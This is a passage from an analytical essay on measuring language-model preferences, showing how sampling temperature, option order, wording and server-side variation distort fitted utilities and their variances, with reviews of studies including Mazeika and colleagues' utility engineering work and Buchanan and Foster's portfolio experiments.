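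*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) deals with the same problem by fixing the utility of the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1. A single parameter, sensitivity, then measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. Without a fixed scale, multiplying all the utilities by some number has the same effect on choices as multiplying the sensitivity by it. Helzner varied sampling temperature to try to change this parameter in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing each model on insurance claims and gambles on urns. The analysis supported a systematic effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner treats the other two as inconclusive, not as evidence that temperature had no effect.

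Ratios between utilities don't have this problem, because the scale cancels. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models book hotel rooms in New York and estimated how heavily each model weighed price and guest reviews. A decisive model has large weights on both. The ratio between them shows how much the model will pay for a better review score, which Kireyev treats as its taste. For one extra review point on a $250 room, GPT-5.4 was willing to pay $107, while the small model Phi-4 Mini was willing to pay $1,071. Across models, this figure was almost uncorrelated with decisiveness ($r = -0.09$). Temperature can imitate a difference in decisiveness, but for one-letter answers it can't change how much a model will pay for better reviews.

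### What happens when researchers change the temperature

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures to check whether their choice of temperature mattered. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across settings. The number of samples per prompt had a larger effect on the means for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes isn't just a result of the temperature setting. But the check compares only means, and because correlation ignores scale, it would equal 1 even if doubling the temperature had halved every mean. The check therefore can't show that the fitted variances or the "confidence" percentages are stable, and the softmax formula implies that they won't be.

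Later experiments also found that rankings change little with temperature. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured Llama-3.3-70B's preferences among 15 countries at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8 and compared them with results at 1.0. The average rank correlation was at least 0.976 at every temperature, and countries moved by no more than about half a place on average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with vendors' recommended settings and found no statistically significant difference for any of eleven models.

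Such stability is partly due to large logit gaps. A gap of 8 gives the leading answer a probability of 0.9997 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 2. If a model has gaps like that on most questions, ordinary changes in temperature will hardly affect its answers. They will mainly affect answers with small gaps, which readers are also most likely to interpret as uncertainty.

Setting the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise also discards information. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give the example of a price cut on a brand of diapers. If the cut raises the probability of choosing the brand from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer at temperature 0 changes, but if it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.49, the answer stays the same. A researcher who sees only the answers would overestimate the price's influence in the first case and miss it in the second.

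The size of an estimated effect can depend on how answers are sampled. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) compared one answer per prompt at temperature 0 with twenty at temperature 1, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one condition, the estimated effect on the model's choices fell from 22.2 to 16.3 percentage points. Both the temperature and the number of answers changed, so temperature may not account for the whole drop.

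When a model also favours a position in the list, lowering the temperature can make a mild preference look like indifference. Suppose the kayak's logit is 0.85 higher than the other option's, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the kayak 95% of the time when it is listed first and 24% of the time when it is listed second, which averages 59% across the two orders. At 0.5, the average is 54%. At 0, the model always picks the first option, so the average is 50%.

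Raising the sampling temperature does not necessarily uncover preferences hidden by a habit of choosing the first option. Kireyev tested five small models that almost always booked the first hotel listed at temperature 0. At 0.7, four of them still did so 89% to 99% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, did so only 52% of the time, but its choices had very little to do with the hotels' features. Someone who saw only this near-even split might have mistaken it for uncertainty between two good hotels.

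*PriceBench* also shows that the randomness in a fitted choice model can come from something other than sampling. Its main results all use temperature 0, where the sampler adds no noise. The fitted model still assigns probabilities between 0 and 1, because price, reviews and the other recorded features don't perfectly predict what a language model will book. This is the economist's kind of randomness from the previous section, and it would remain even if every booking were repeatable.

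### The draw and the distribution

All of this depends on distinguishing the draw, which is the answer from one run, from the distribution, which is the set of probabilities the software draws from. Sun and Zhang call them "model choice" and "model belief", though they take no position on whether language models have beliefs in any substantive sense. Four situations illustrate the difference for a model with a logit gap of 0.85.

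Under greedy decoding, where the top token is always taken, the model picks the kayak every time. The network's computation is the same as before, except for how the token is chosen at the end. If the 30% of answers for the horse had been the model's doubt, a user could have removed that doubt by changing a setting, without giving the model any new information about horses.

Fixing the random seed has a similar effect at any temperature. The seed determines the sequence of numbers the random number generator produces, so ten runs with the same seed and logits give the same answer. The model looks certain in its preference for the kayak with one seed and for the horse with another. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) goes further in separating the noise from the logits by storing the shocks behind one text and replaying them on the logits for a different prompt. With the earlier shocks of 0.2 for "A"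 and 0.9 for "B", the answer at temperature 1 stays "A" as long as the logit for "A" is more than 0.7 above the logit for "B".

A researcher can also read the 0.70 from the logits without sampling any answers, so the 0.70 can't be variation among answers the model has given.

Finally, suppose a researcher asks the question a hundred times in fresh conversations. Each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the model should choose the kayak 70 times, give or take five. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its repeated queries, which share no state and have arbitrary run numbers.

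The last case sets the model apart from Ruth. Something in her, such as her mood or plans, can change between answers, but when a model replies with a single letter, only the random number differs between runs. Running the model a hundred times is a slow way to estimate one probability, and variation in the answers doesn't show that the model changed its mind.

### When an early draw becomes part of the question

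A model that reasons before answering works differently. Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next set of logits. An accidental first word about rivers can lead to a paragraph about paddling, and by the time the model reaches its final letter, the kayak may be almost certain. The overall probability is an average over all the transcripts $g$ that the model might write:

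$$P(\text{kayak}) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{kayak} \mid g)$$

A total probability of 0.70 for the kayak can arise in different ways. Every transcript might leave the final choice at 70/30, so the reasoning doesn't change the odds. Or 70% of transcripts might make the kayak nearly certain, while the other 30% make the horse nearly certain. The variation then arises during the reasoning, and the final draw adds almost none.

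Sun and Zhang offer a way to separate variation that arises earlier in an answer from variation in the final draw, where the model samples the token that decides its choice. They asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. The model often began with a few words such as "I would choose to buy", and the deciding token came sixth on average. The variance of the choices is the variance of the probability just before the final draw plus the average variance from the draw itself. For Pampers, the variance of the choices averaged 0.111 across prices and the variance of the probability averaged 0.0046, so about 4% of the variation came from differences earlier in the answer and 96% from the final draw. These answers were short, and long reasoning could change the shares a great deal.

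Temperature only widens or narrows the gap between two options when a model answers with a single letter, but it can reverse their ranking when the model reasons first. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. The most likely beginning always leads to the horse, and the other two always lead to the kayak, so the model picks the kayak 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely beginning, which reduces the kayak's share to 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25. At 0, the model always picks the horse.

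This reversal is a constructed case, and real answers may be more stable. On *GYROval*, models made the same choice with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items. But reasoning can considerably change how strong a preference is. When Kireyev asked models to reason before booking, still at temperature 0, the value of a review point fell in all five models that completed the test. For Phi-4 Mini it dropped from $1,020 to $147. Neither condition had sampling noise, so the change came from the reasoning.

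Sampled reasoning is closer to the case in which Ruth's answers vary with the considerations that occur to her. If a model's transcripts contain different considerations, and its answers would become consistent once it had weighed all of them, the variation is a better candidate for preference uncertainty than variation in one-letter replies. Which consideration appears still depends on the random number generator, but the network determines what follows from it. The reasoning would also have to influence the answer, rather than just justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

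### Whether noise on an external dial can be the model's uncertainty

For one-letter answers, the case against reading the spread as uncertainty has five steps:

1. A chooser's uncertainty about its preferences is a state of the chooser.
2. For a given prompt, the network computes the same logits at every temperature.
3. So if the model is uncertain between the kayak and the horse, it is equally uncertain at every temperature.
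4. The spread of its answers changes with the temperature.
5. So the spread of its answers is not its uncertainty.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) makes the closest published version of this argument, though about degrees of belief rather than preferences. It argues that if a model has degrees of belief, they are presumably encoded in its weights, whereas the user sets the temperature. The frequencies of the model's answers depend on both, so they aren't reliable evidence of what the model believes.

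Step 2 is a fact about how the software works. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemini was asked to estimate its own temperature, it replied in most cases that it didn't have one. That was wrong, but the setting isn't part of the text the network processes, so the model can at best guess it from what it has written.

A critic could reject step 1 by counting the network, the temperature and the random number generator together as the chooser. Changing the temperature would then change the chooser, much as a drink might make Ruth less decisive. But two users with different temperature settings would then be talking to two choosers with different amounts of doubt about the same kayak, even though neither chooser knew anything the other didn't. Doubt that grows when someone raises the temperature, with no change in reasons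 or information, isn't the preference uncertainty described in the previous section.

The argument is sound for one-letter answers, but its conclusion is narrow. It shows that the spread isn't the same thing as the model's uncertainty, and the spread could still be a way of measuring it. The brightness of a photograph depends on the exposure time, yet anyone who knows the exposure time can work out how bright the scene was. Similarly, a researcher who knows the temperature can recover the logit gap from the choice probability $p$:

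$$z_A - z_B = T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.845 at a temperature of 0.5 and one of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 both give a logit gap of 0.85 between the two options, once the log-odds are multiplied by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster make this correction when they multiply a sensitivity estimated from sampled choices by the temperature. The correction fails if the provider hides the temperature, if the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, or if the model has reasoned first.

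This supports the best reply to the argument, which is that the distribution is a property of the model even if the individual draw isn't. The network computed a gap of 0.85 between the kayak and the horse. It might have computed a gap of 8 between the kayak and an asteroid impact, and those gaps differ before any sampling happens. So the model contains something graded that the temperature setting doesn't create.

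It is unclear what the gap measures. The coin toss prompt also produced a gap of 0.85, so a small gap can't always mean that the model is torn between two things it wants. The model's own statements don't settle this either. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to state its choice probabilities for the diapers, the figures differed markedly from those implied by its choices.

Another reply defends the number 0.70 itself by arguing that a temperature of 1 isn't arbitrary, because pre-training scores the model on the probabilities it gives at that setting. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If "A" follows some text 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.611, when the model gives "A" a probability of 0.70. Using the same logits at a temperature of 0.5 would sharpen the distribution and raise the average penalty to 0.677, while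 a temperature of 2 would flatten it and raise the penalty to 0.631.

This makes temperature 1 special, but only as the setting at which the model's forecasts of text were scored. A well-calibrated forecast that the next letter will be "A" isn't by itself a preference for what "A" stands for, and post-training changes the weights for purposes other than forecasting text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* considers a similar reply about beliefs. It allows that answer frequencies may be informative when users avoid unusual temperatures and sampling methods, but finds no clear mechanism that would make them reliable.

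For one-letter answers, the order of two options under a given prompt stays the same at any positive temperature, and so do the ratios between logit gaps. The absolute size of the spread changes with temperature, so it is informative only if the researcher states the temperature and has a reason to care about that one. Variation in the answers from run to run gives no information beyond the probabilities they are sampled from.

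Temperature sampling can't explain why a fit would give the kayak a standard deviation of 0.2 and the horse one of 1.11. The sampler adds a shock of the same typical size to every token, with a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the temperature, and it attaches the shocks to the letters "A" and "B", whatever outcomes they stand for. If each outcome had one fixed utility that fed into the logits the same way every time, all 500 outcomes should have roughly the same fitted standard deviation. Changing the temperature would raise or lower them all together.

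## What a fitted variance mixes together

If the fitted variance is much larger for the horse than for the kayak, something other than the sampler must cause the difference. The cause could be the layout or wording of the question, the machines that run the model, or the way the researcher adds up the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders of the options, so the fitting program uses only the total. If the model chooses the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, the pair enters the data as 0.7, whether it chose the kayak seven times in each order or ten times in one order and four in the other.

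### Splitting the variance of a choice

Give each answer a score of 1 for the kayak and 0 for the horse. If the model picks the kayak with probability $p$, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an even split and 0 when the answer is certain. Now suppose the answers come from $n$ equally common versions of the question. Version $v$ gives the kayak a probability of $p_v$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. Then

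$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v p_v(1-p_v) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_v (p_v-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average variance within a version, which comes from drawing tokens at random. The second is the variance of the probability across versions. The identity holds because the first term equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_v^2$, and the second equals the average of $p_v^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, so the averages of $p_v^2$ cancel and leave $\bar p - \bar p^2$.

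Suppose the model picks the kayak with probability 0.95 when it is option A and 0.45 when it is option B. Across the two orders, the average probability is 0.70 and the total variance is 0.21. Of that variance, 0.1475 comes from sampling within each order, and 0.0625, or about 30%, comes from the order of the options. The average of 0.70 also doesn't match the model's probability of picking the kayak under either prompt.

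A model that always answers "A" is the extreme case. It picks the kayak with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so the variance is 0.25 = 0 + 0.25. Anyone who knows the order of the options can predict every answer, even though the pooled record looks like a series of fair coin tosses.

Removing the sampling noise doesn't necessarily make the pooled answers more consistent. The table shows what happens to the first model as the temperature falls.

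| Temperature | Kayak as option A | Kayak as option B | Pooled probability | Total variance | Part from sampling | Part from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

At temperature 0, this model behaves exactly like the one that always answers "A", and its pooled variance is higher than it was with sampling noise.

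### How the parts end up in one number

The Thurstonian formula has no term for order, so the fitting program has to reproduce every pooled frequency, whatever its cause, using only means and variances.

An order effect could give the horse an unusually large variance. Suppose that, without any order effect, a model would pick the horse over a coffee mug 88% of the time, a logit gap of 2. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap between their means is 1.33. Now suppose that something about the horse's description shifts the model's choice by 3 logits towards whichever option comes first. The model then picks the horse 99% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, or 63% overall. To reproduce 63% without moving the means, the fit has to raise the horse's standard deviation from 0.8 to about 3.9. In practice, the fit would adjust the means too. Someone who read the variance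 as the model's uncertainty would conclude that the model was very unsure about the horse.

The fitted variance also depends on what the researcher varied. If the kayak were always listed first, the model that always answers "A" would seem to prefer it with complete certainty, but if both orders were pooled, the same model would seem to have no preference. Wording can also affect the variance. Mazeika and colleagues used one wording throughout their main experiments, so if that wording pushes the model towards some outcomes, the effect is included in the fitted means and looks like part of how much the model values those outcomes. Pooling several wordings would move some of that effect into the variances.

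Answers that don't fit any single ranking also look like noise. Suppose a language model picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the mug, and the mug over the kayak, every time and in both orders. Each item has one win and one loss, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50/50 split for every pair, even though the language model's answers never vary.

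### Order effects as a sign of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling the two orders. A forced choice has no option for "about the same", so an obvious way for an indifferent model to answer is to always pick "A". People filling in a questionnaire might do the same. Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a choice probability of 0.5, which is the right result for two outcomes the model likes equally. On this view, an order effect is evidence about the model's preferences rather than a source of error.

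An example with money shows how the defence is supposed to work. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first when choosing between a car and $3,000, but takes $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders. The natural reading is that the car is worth about $3,000 to the model, and order only breaks the tie. If the model were simply biased toward the letter "A", it would have picked the option labelled "A" at $10,000 and $1,000 as well.

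This pattern rules out a model that ignores the options, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a preference weaker than the habit would produce the same pattern. Let $d$ be the logit gap in favour of the car and $b$ the bonus for coming first. The total gap is $d + b$ when the car comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second. The model's most likely answer therefore changes with the order whenever $d$ lies between $-b$ and $b$, whereas indifference requires $d$ to be zero.

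The small-improvement test can tell these apart. If the model also picks whichever option comes first when the sum is $2,000 or $6,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and each sum unless it is also indifferent between the two sums. If order decides the choice over a wide range of sums, that would point to a strong habit or to incomparable options, while a narrow range would support the defence.

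If the fitted utilities predict held-out comparisons better when the researcher pools both orders, that is a good reason to balance the orders, but it supports the defence less than it seems to because it doesn't explain why the model was sensitive to order. A fit with one mean per outcome can't represent an order effect, so cancelling the effect should improve the predictions whatever its cause. For example, a model with strict preferences over everything and a fixed bonus for the first option is never indifferent, but pooling would make its answers easier to predict too.

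### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

In their July 2026 study, Buchanan and Foster measured order effects separately instead of averaging them away. They asked twelve models to choose an annual investment portfolio. Each option had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models answered with one letter at a temperature of 1, without reasoning first. The researchers could read the logits of the seven open-weight models directly. For the five commercial models, they mostly relied on repeated samples, 20 to 50 per question.

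They asked nearly every question twice, the second time with the two portfolios swapped. If $\Delta u$ is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" in the original and $\Delta u'$ is the same difference in the mirrored version, their corrected gap is

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta u - \Delta u')$$

If the preference for the first portfolio is $d$ and the bonus for option A is $b$, the original gap is $d + b$ and the mirrored gap is $-d + b$. Half the difference between the gaps is $d$, and half their sum is $b$.

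This isn't the same as pooling the answers. Take the earlier model with a preference of 0.85 for the kayak and a bonus of 2 for the first option. Pooling its answers gives a choice probability of 0.59, whereas correcting the logits first gives 0.70. Pooling removes the direction of the order effect but still lets it flatten the preference. (The correction assumes that the bonus is the same in both versions.)

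After this correction, the models looked much like rational investors. Every model always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. The models' rankings were also close to transitive. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, Buchanan and Foster found that it also preferred the first to the third in 85.7% to 100% of cases.

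Two other tests went much worse. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a model that responded only to content should have split its answers evenly. Buchanan and Foster call this property reflexivity. Their index is 1 minus the difference between the two labels' shares of the answers, so an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same label scores 0. In the other test, they added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals, which shouldn't change the odds of choosing one original over the other. The index of independence falls from 1 towards 0 as those odds shift.

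| Model | Reflexivity (identical options) | Transitivity | Independence (worse third option) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
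| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

GPT-4o's reflexivity of 0.009 means that, on average, it chose one of two identical portfolios more than 99% of the time, even though there was nothing to prefer. A choice probability near 1 in a single order therefore doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues' "confidence" figures avoid this problem because they pool both orders, so a model that always gives the same letter scores 0.5. But anyone who asks a question in only one order, as most users do, can't tell a strong preference from a habit of giving the same letter.

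The independence results show that the strength of a preference between two options depends on what else is offered. If all of Gemma 4's comparisons had shifted by the same amount, an index of 0.122 would mean that adding a worse third option multiplied or divided the odds between the original two by about 15. A 70/30 split would then become either 97/3 or 13/87. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the same split would become about 73/27 or 67/33. The kayak studies use only pairs, so this effect can't inflate their variances, but it suggests that the gap between two options isn't a fixed property of those options.

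Buchanan and Foster also provide the best test here of the indifference defence, because they counted how often a model picked the same slot in both orders. The seven open-weight models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did it in 14% of comparisons that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility.

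Order matters most where preferences are weakest, as the defence predicts, but a fixed bonus would produce the same pattern. The bonus also seems large enough to hide real preferences. For Qwen 3 (14B) it averaged about 1.4 logits, which at a temperature of 1 is equivalent to an 80/20 preference, so preferences almost that strong could change direction when the researcher swapped the options. Buchanan and Foster's 14% figure shows that position also decides some choices between portfolios that differ. They write that the failure on identical options has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but that reasoning doesn't apply to these choices.

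Asking the models to reason first increased the effect of position in all four that Buchanan and Foster tested. The bonus rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits for Llama 3.1 (8B), from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 (8B), it switched from 0.30 for the first option to 1.14 for the second. If models relied on position only when they had no other basis for choosing, one would expect reasoning to reduce its effect.

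### Different words for the same question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted change when the questions are presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long stretches of software engineering text. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means correlated highly across all of these variations.

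That is useful evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one phrasing. But like their temperature check, this check doesn't measure variances or scale, so it wouldn't detect a rewording that halved every difference between outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster's results show that rewording can change a model's measured taste, not just how decisive it is. They repeated their experiment with a compact layout and with a more neutral phrasing, and estimated how heavily each open-weight model penalised risk. This estimate is a ratio, so temperature doesn't affect it. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the neutral phrasing and 0.0002 with the compact layout, which is close to ignoring risk.

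A dispute about human lives raises the same issue. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between groups of people, meaning how many lives saved in one group have the same utility as one life saved in another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

A critic reran these experiments with the released code and discussed the results online with Mazeika, the study's first author. With the original wording, the critic found a rate of 5.9 Christian lives to one atheist life. The critic then made the options mutually exclusive by adding to each one, such as saving 600 Christians or saving 500 Muslims, that the people in the other group would die. The rate fell to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The rate between Americans and Japanese fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

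The nationalities stayed in the same order, with Nigerians above Japanese and Japanese above Americans. But the largest difference, between Nigerian and American lives, shrank from a factor of about 12 to about 2. This fits well with the high correlations in the original study, because a rewording can preserve a ranking while removing most of the difference between the ranked items.

According to the critic, the models took the question to be about news. A report that someone, somewhere, has recovered from a terminal illness isn't very surprising, while an unexpected gift of $30 is. In one test, GPT-4o-mini chose $30 for itself over saving a stranger's life 68% of the time, and its output gave the money's tangible benefit as the reason. With the options swapped, it chose the life 99.999% of the time. With the new wording, it chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders.

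The variance formula also applies to a real case, the $30 example. The model chose the life with probability 0.32 in one order and nearly 1 in the other, for a pooled probability of 0.66. The total variance of 0.224 is the sum of the average variance within orders, 0.109, and the variance between orders, 0.116 (with rounding). The order of the options therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the apparent hesitation between a life and $30.

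Mazeika replied that the model was meant to compare two states of the world, each implied by a piece of news, against an assumed baseline. Making the options mutually exclusive changes the states being compared, so the utilities needn't match. Mazeika agreed that the paper should have been clearer about this, and that the models don't have a single utility function, since the exchange rates also change when models reason before answering. On the $30 example, Mazeika found that GPT-4o-mini always saved the life, and pointed out that sums of money came near the bottom of the fitted rankings.

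Mazeika later argued that one version of the question, about people "who would otherwise die", already implied that only one group could be saved. The critic replied that the published figures seemed to come from a version without that phrase, and asked why saying so explicitly had changed the rates so much if it was already clear.

Mazeika's first reply is a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency, since two questions with different meanings can have different answers. But it weakens the published interpretation, because if the utilities measure how welcome a piece of news is, a ratio between them isn't the number of Christians the model would let die to save one atheist. If the two wordings mean the same thing, the difference between them is a framing effect, and a fit to the pooled answers would count part of it as variance.

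Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested fifty wordings of one question in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and used the paraphrases to ask five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented city names. Each model compared 200 pairs per category in both orders under every paraphrase, which makes 20,000 comparisons per category.

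Some preferences were fairly stable. All five models favoured names that have been popular in recent years and larger numbers, choosing the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. The title refers to a mild liking for soft, round sounds. The effect of position varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first 82% of the time, while the other four did so 51% to 57% of the time.

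Blumer and colleagues also split the variance of the results, much as in the formula above but with separate terms for the wording and the pair. Depending on the model and category, wording accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance and the particular pair for 3% to 42%. The rest was residual noise. The analysis has no separate term for order, so the residual doesn't measure sampling alone. The effect of wording exceeded what chance would produce in 12 of 14 combinations of model and category. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash's choices between numbers and between names.

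Small changes in wording also altered how consistent the answers were. Using an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest answers. When the question was which of two numbers the model would "put first", only 0.2% of its answers contradicted the best ranking. When it was which number the model would "personally fancy", a third did. When asked which to "put first", the model probably followed numerical order. Answers can therefore be almost perfectly consistent because the model has understood the question as a sorting task.

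Choices between arbitrary numbers are presumably more sensitive to wording than a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so these percentages may overstate the problem for the original 500 outcomes. Close calls between those outcomes are a fairer comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues designed their selection procedure to find them.

### The same request at different times

Even with the order and the wording fixed, the choice probability may vary. When the critic went back to the $30 question, identical requests to OpenAI's servers sometimes returned probabilities of about 60/40 in favour of the money and sometimes about 90/10 in favour of the life. The same distribution tended to come back for several requests in a row. The critic didn't establish the cause, but suspected the software, which may perform the model's calculations in a different order from one request to the next.

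If both states were equally common, the life would have a probability of 0.40 half the time and 0.90 the other half. The average would be 0.65 and the variance 0.2275. Of that variance, 0.165 would come from the random draw and 0.0625, more than a quarter, from changes on the server that have nothing to do with the question.

Mazeika hadn't seen this problem. In OpenAI's web interface, the model chose the life with a probability above 95% on the same question, and repeated runs of the whole experiment gave nearly identical exchange rates. The critic replied that a researcher who collects only letters wouldn't notice such shifts. A string of A's and B's doesn't show whether each came from a probability of 0.40 or 0.90.

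The stable exchange rates suggest that the fitted means are reliable, since errors in individual pairs partly cancel. For a single pair, the problem could be serious, because the standard error for ten or twenty answers assumes they all come from the same distribution. Ten requests sent within a minute might all reach the model in the same state, and their answers would then agree with one another more than with answers to ten requests sent an hour later. The evidence is one person's report about one small model, though, and most shifts of this kind may be far smaller.

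### Taking the variance apart

A researcher can measure most of these components by recording the order, labels, wording and time of every answer before combining the answers. Sampling noise is the easiest to identify because it can be calculated exactly from the logits. Swapping the options measures the order effect, but it changes both the position and the letter of each option, so a separate test with other labels is needed to distinguish the two. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. Using several paraphrases and several sessions would measure the effects of wording and time.

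Some of these components are closer to preference uncertainty than others. The order of two options gives the model no information about kayaks or horses, so if its answer changes when only the order does, it can't be responding to a reason. The change may still indicate that the preference is weak. Wording is harder to classify, because a paraphrase can raise different considerations or change what the question means. If a model weighs exercise under one phrasing and company under another, some of the variance across wordings could reflect real doubt about which matters more.

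The critic also suggested that a researcher could treat position as having its own utility and work out what it is worth to the model. Buchanan and Foster's estimates make this possible for portfolios. Dividing a model's bonus for position by the weight it gives to expected return expresses the bonus in percentage points of return. For Qwen 3 (14B), coming first is worth a little over two percentage points a year. Gemma 4 favours the second position, which is worth about 0.4 points. For Llama 3.1 (70B), coming first is worth nearly four points, so treating choice frequencies as values implies that Llama would give up that much annual return to own the portfolio labelled "A".

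## The argument that coherent values emerge with scale

Order and wording matter most when two outcomes are close. The overall ranking of the 500 outcomes barely moved when Mazeika and colleagues changed the temperature, the language or the labels, and their case for values in language models starts from that kind of stability. In outline, Mazeika and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A model answers each question in a fresh conversation, yet its answers fit a single utility function.
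2. As models become more capable, the fit improves, the choices become more decisive, and contradictions between them become rarer.
3. A simple statistical tool can recover the fitted utilities from the activity inside the network.
4. When models answer in their own words, they tend to name the outcome with the highest fitted utility.
5. So language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and these emerge without anyone programming them in.

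The conclusion can be read modestly or ambitiously. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues explain that they use "utility" in its technical sense. If an agent's preferences are complete and free of cycles, a utility function can represent them, whatever the agent cares about. But the paper's opening chart includes the statement that "AIs are acquiring their own goals and values", and the Center for AI Safety's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter for general readers, describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

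### The evidence for a trend

Eighteen of the 23 models have downloadable weights, and five are commercial. They date from 2023 and 2024 and range from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. "Scale" in this study mostly means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, rather than its number of parameters.

| What Mazeika and colleagues measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
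|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Average "confidence" (size of the majority) | 0.87 |
| Logarithm of the probability of a preference cycle | −0.79 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error in valuing lotteries with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing a state by what it leads to | −0.56 |
| Share of free-form answers that name the top outcome | 0.87 |
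| Spread of utilities among models with similar scores | −0.98 |

Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a mug and a mug to a kayak, drops below 1% in the largest models, but GPT-4o's published figure converts to about 2.5%. For the simulated responder that tossed a coin for every answer, the figure was about 33%. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for the coin-tosser's.

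The lottery tests check the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the kayak has a utility of 0.6 and the horse 0, then under expected utility theory a 50/50 chance of getting either one has a utility of 0.3, the probability-weighted average. The team fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the weighted average. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the weighted average over the individual candidates.

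Another test used 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The other outcome is burning out. If a model values hard work only for its results, the utility it assigns to working hard should be 0.7 times the utility of promotion plus 0.3 times the utility of burning out. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The trend disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced Bob's chances.

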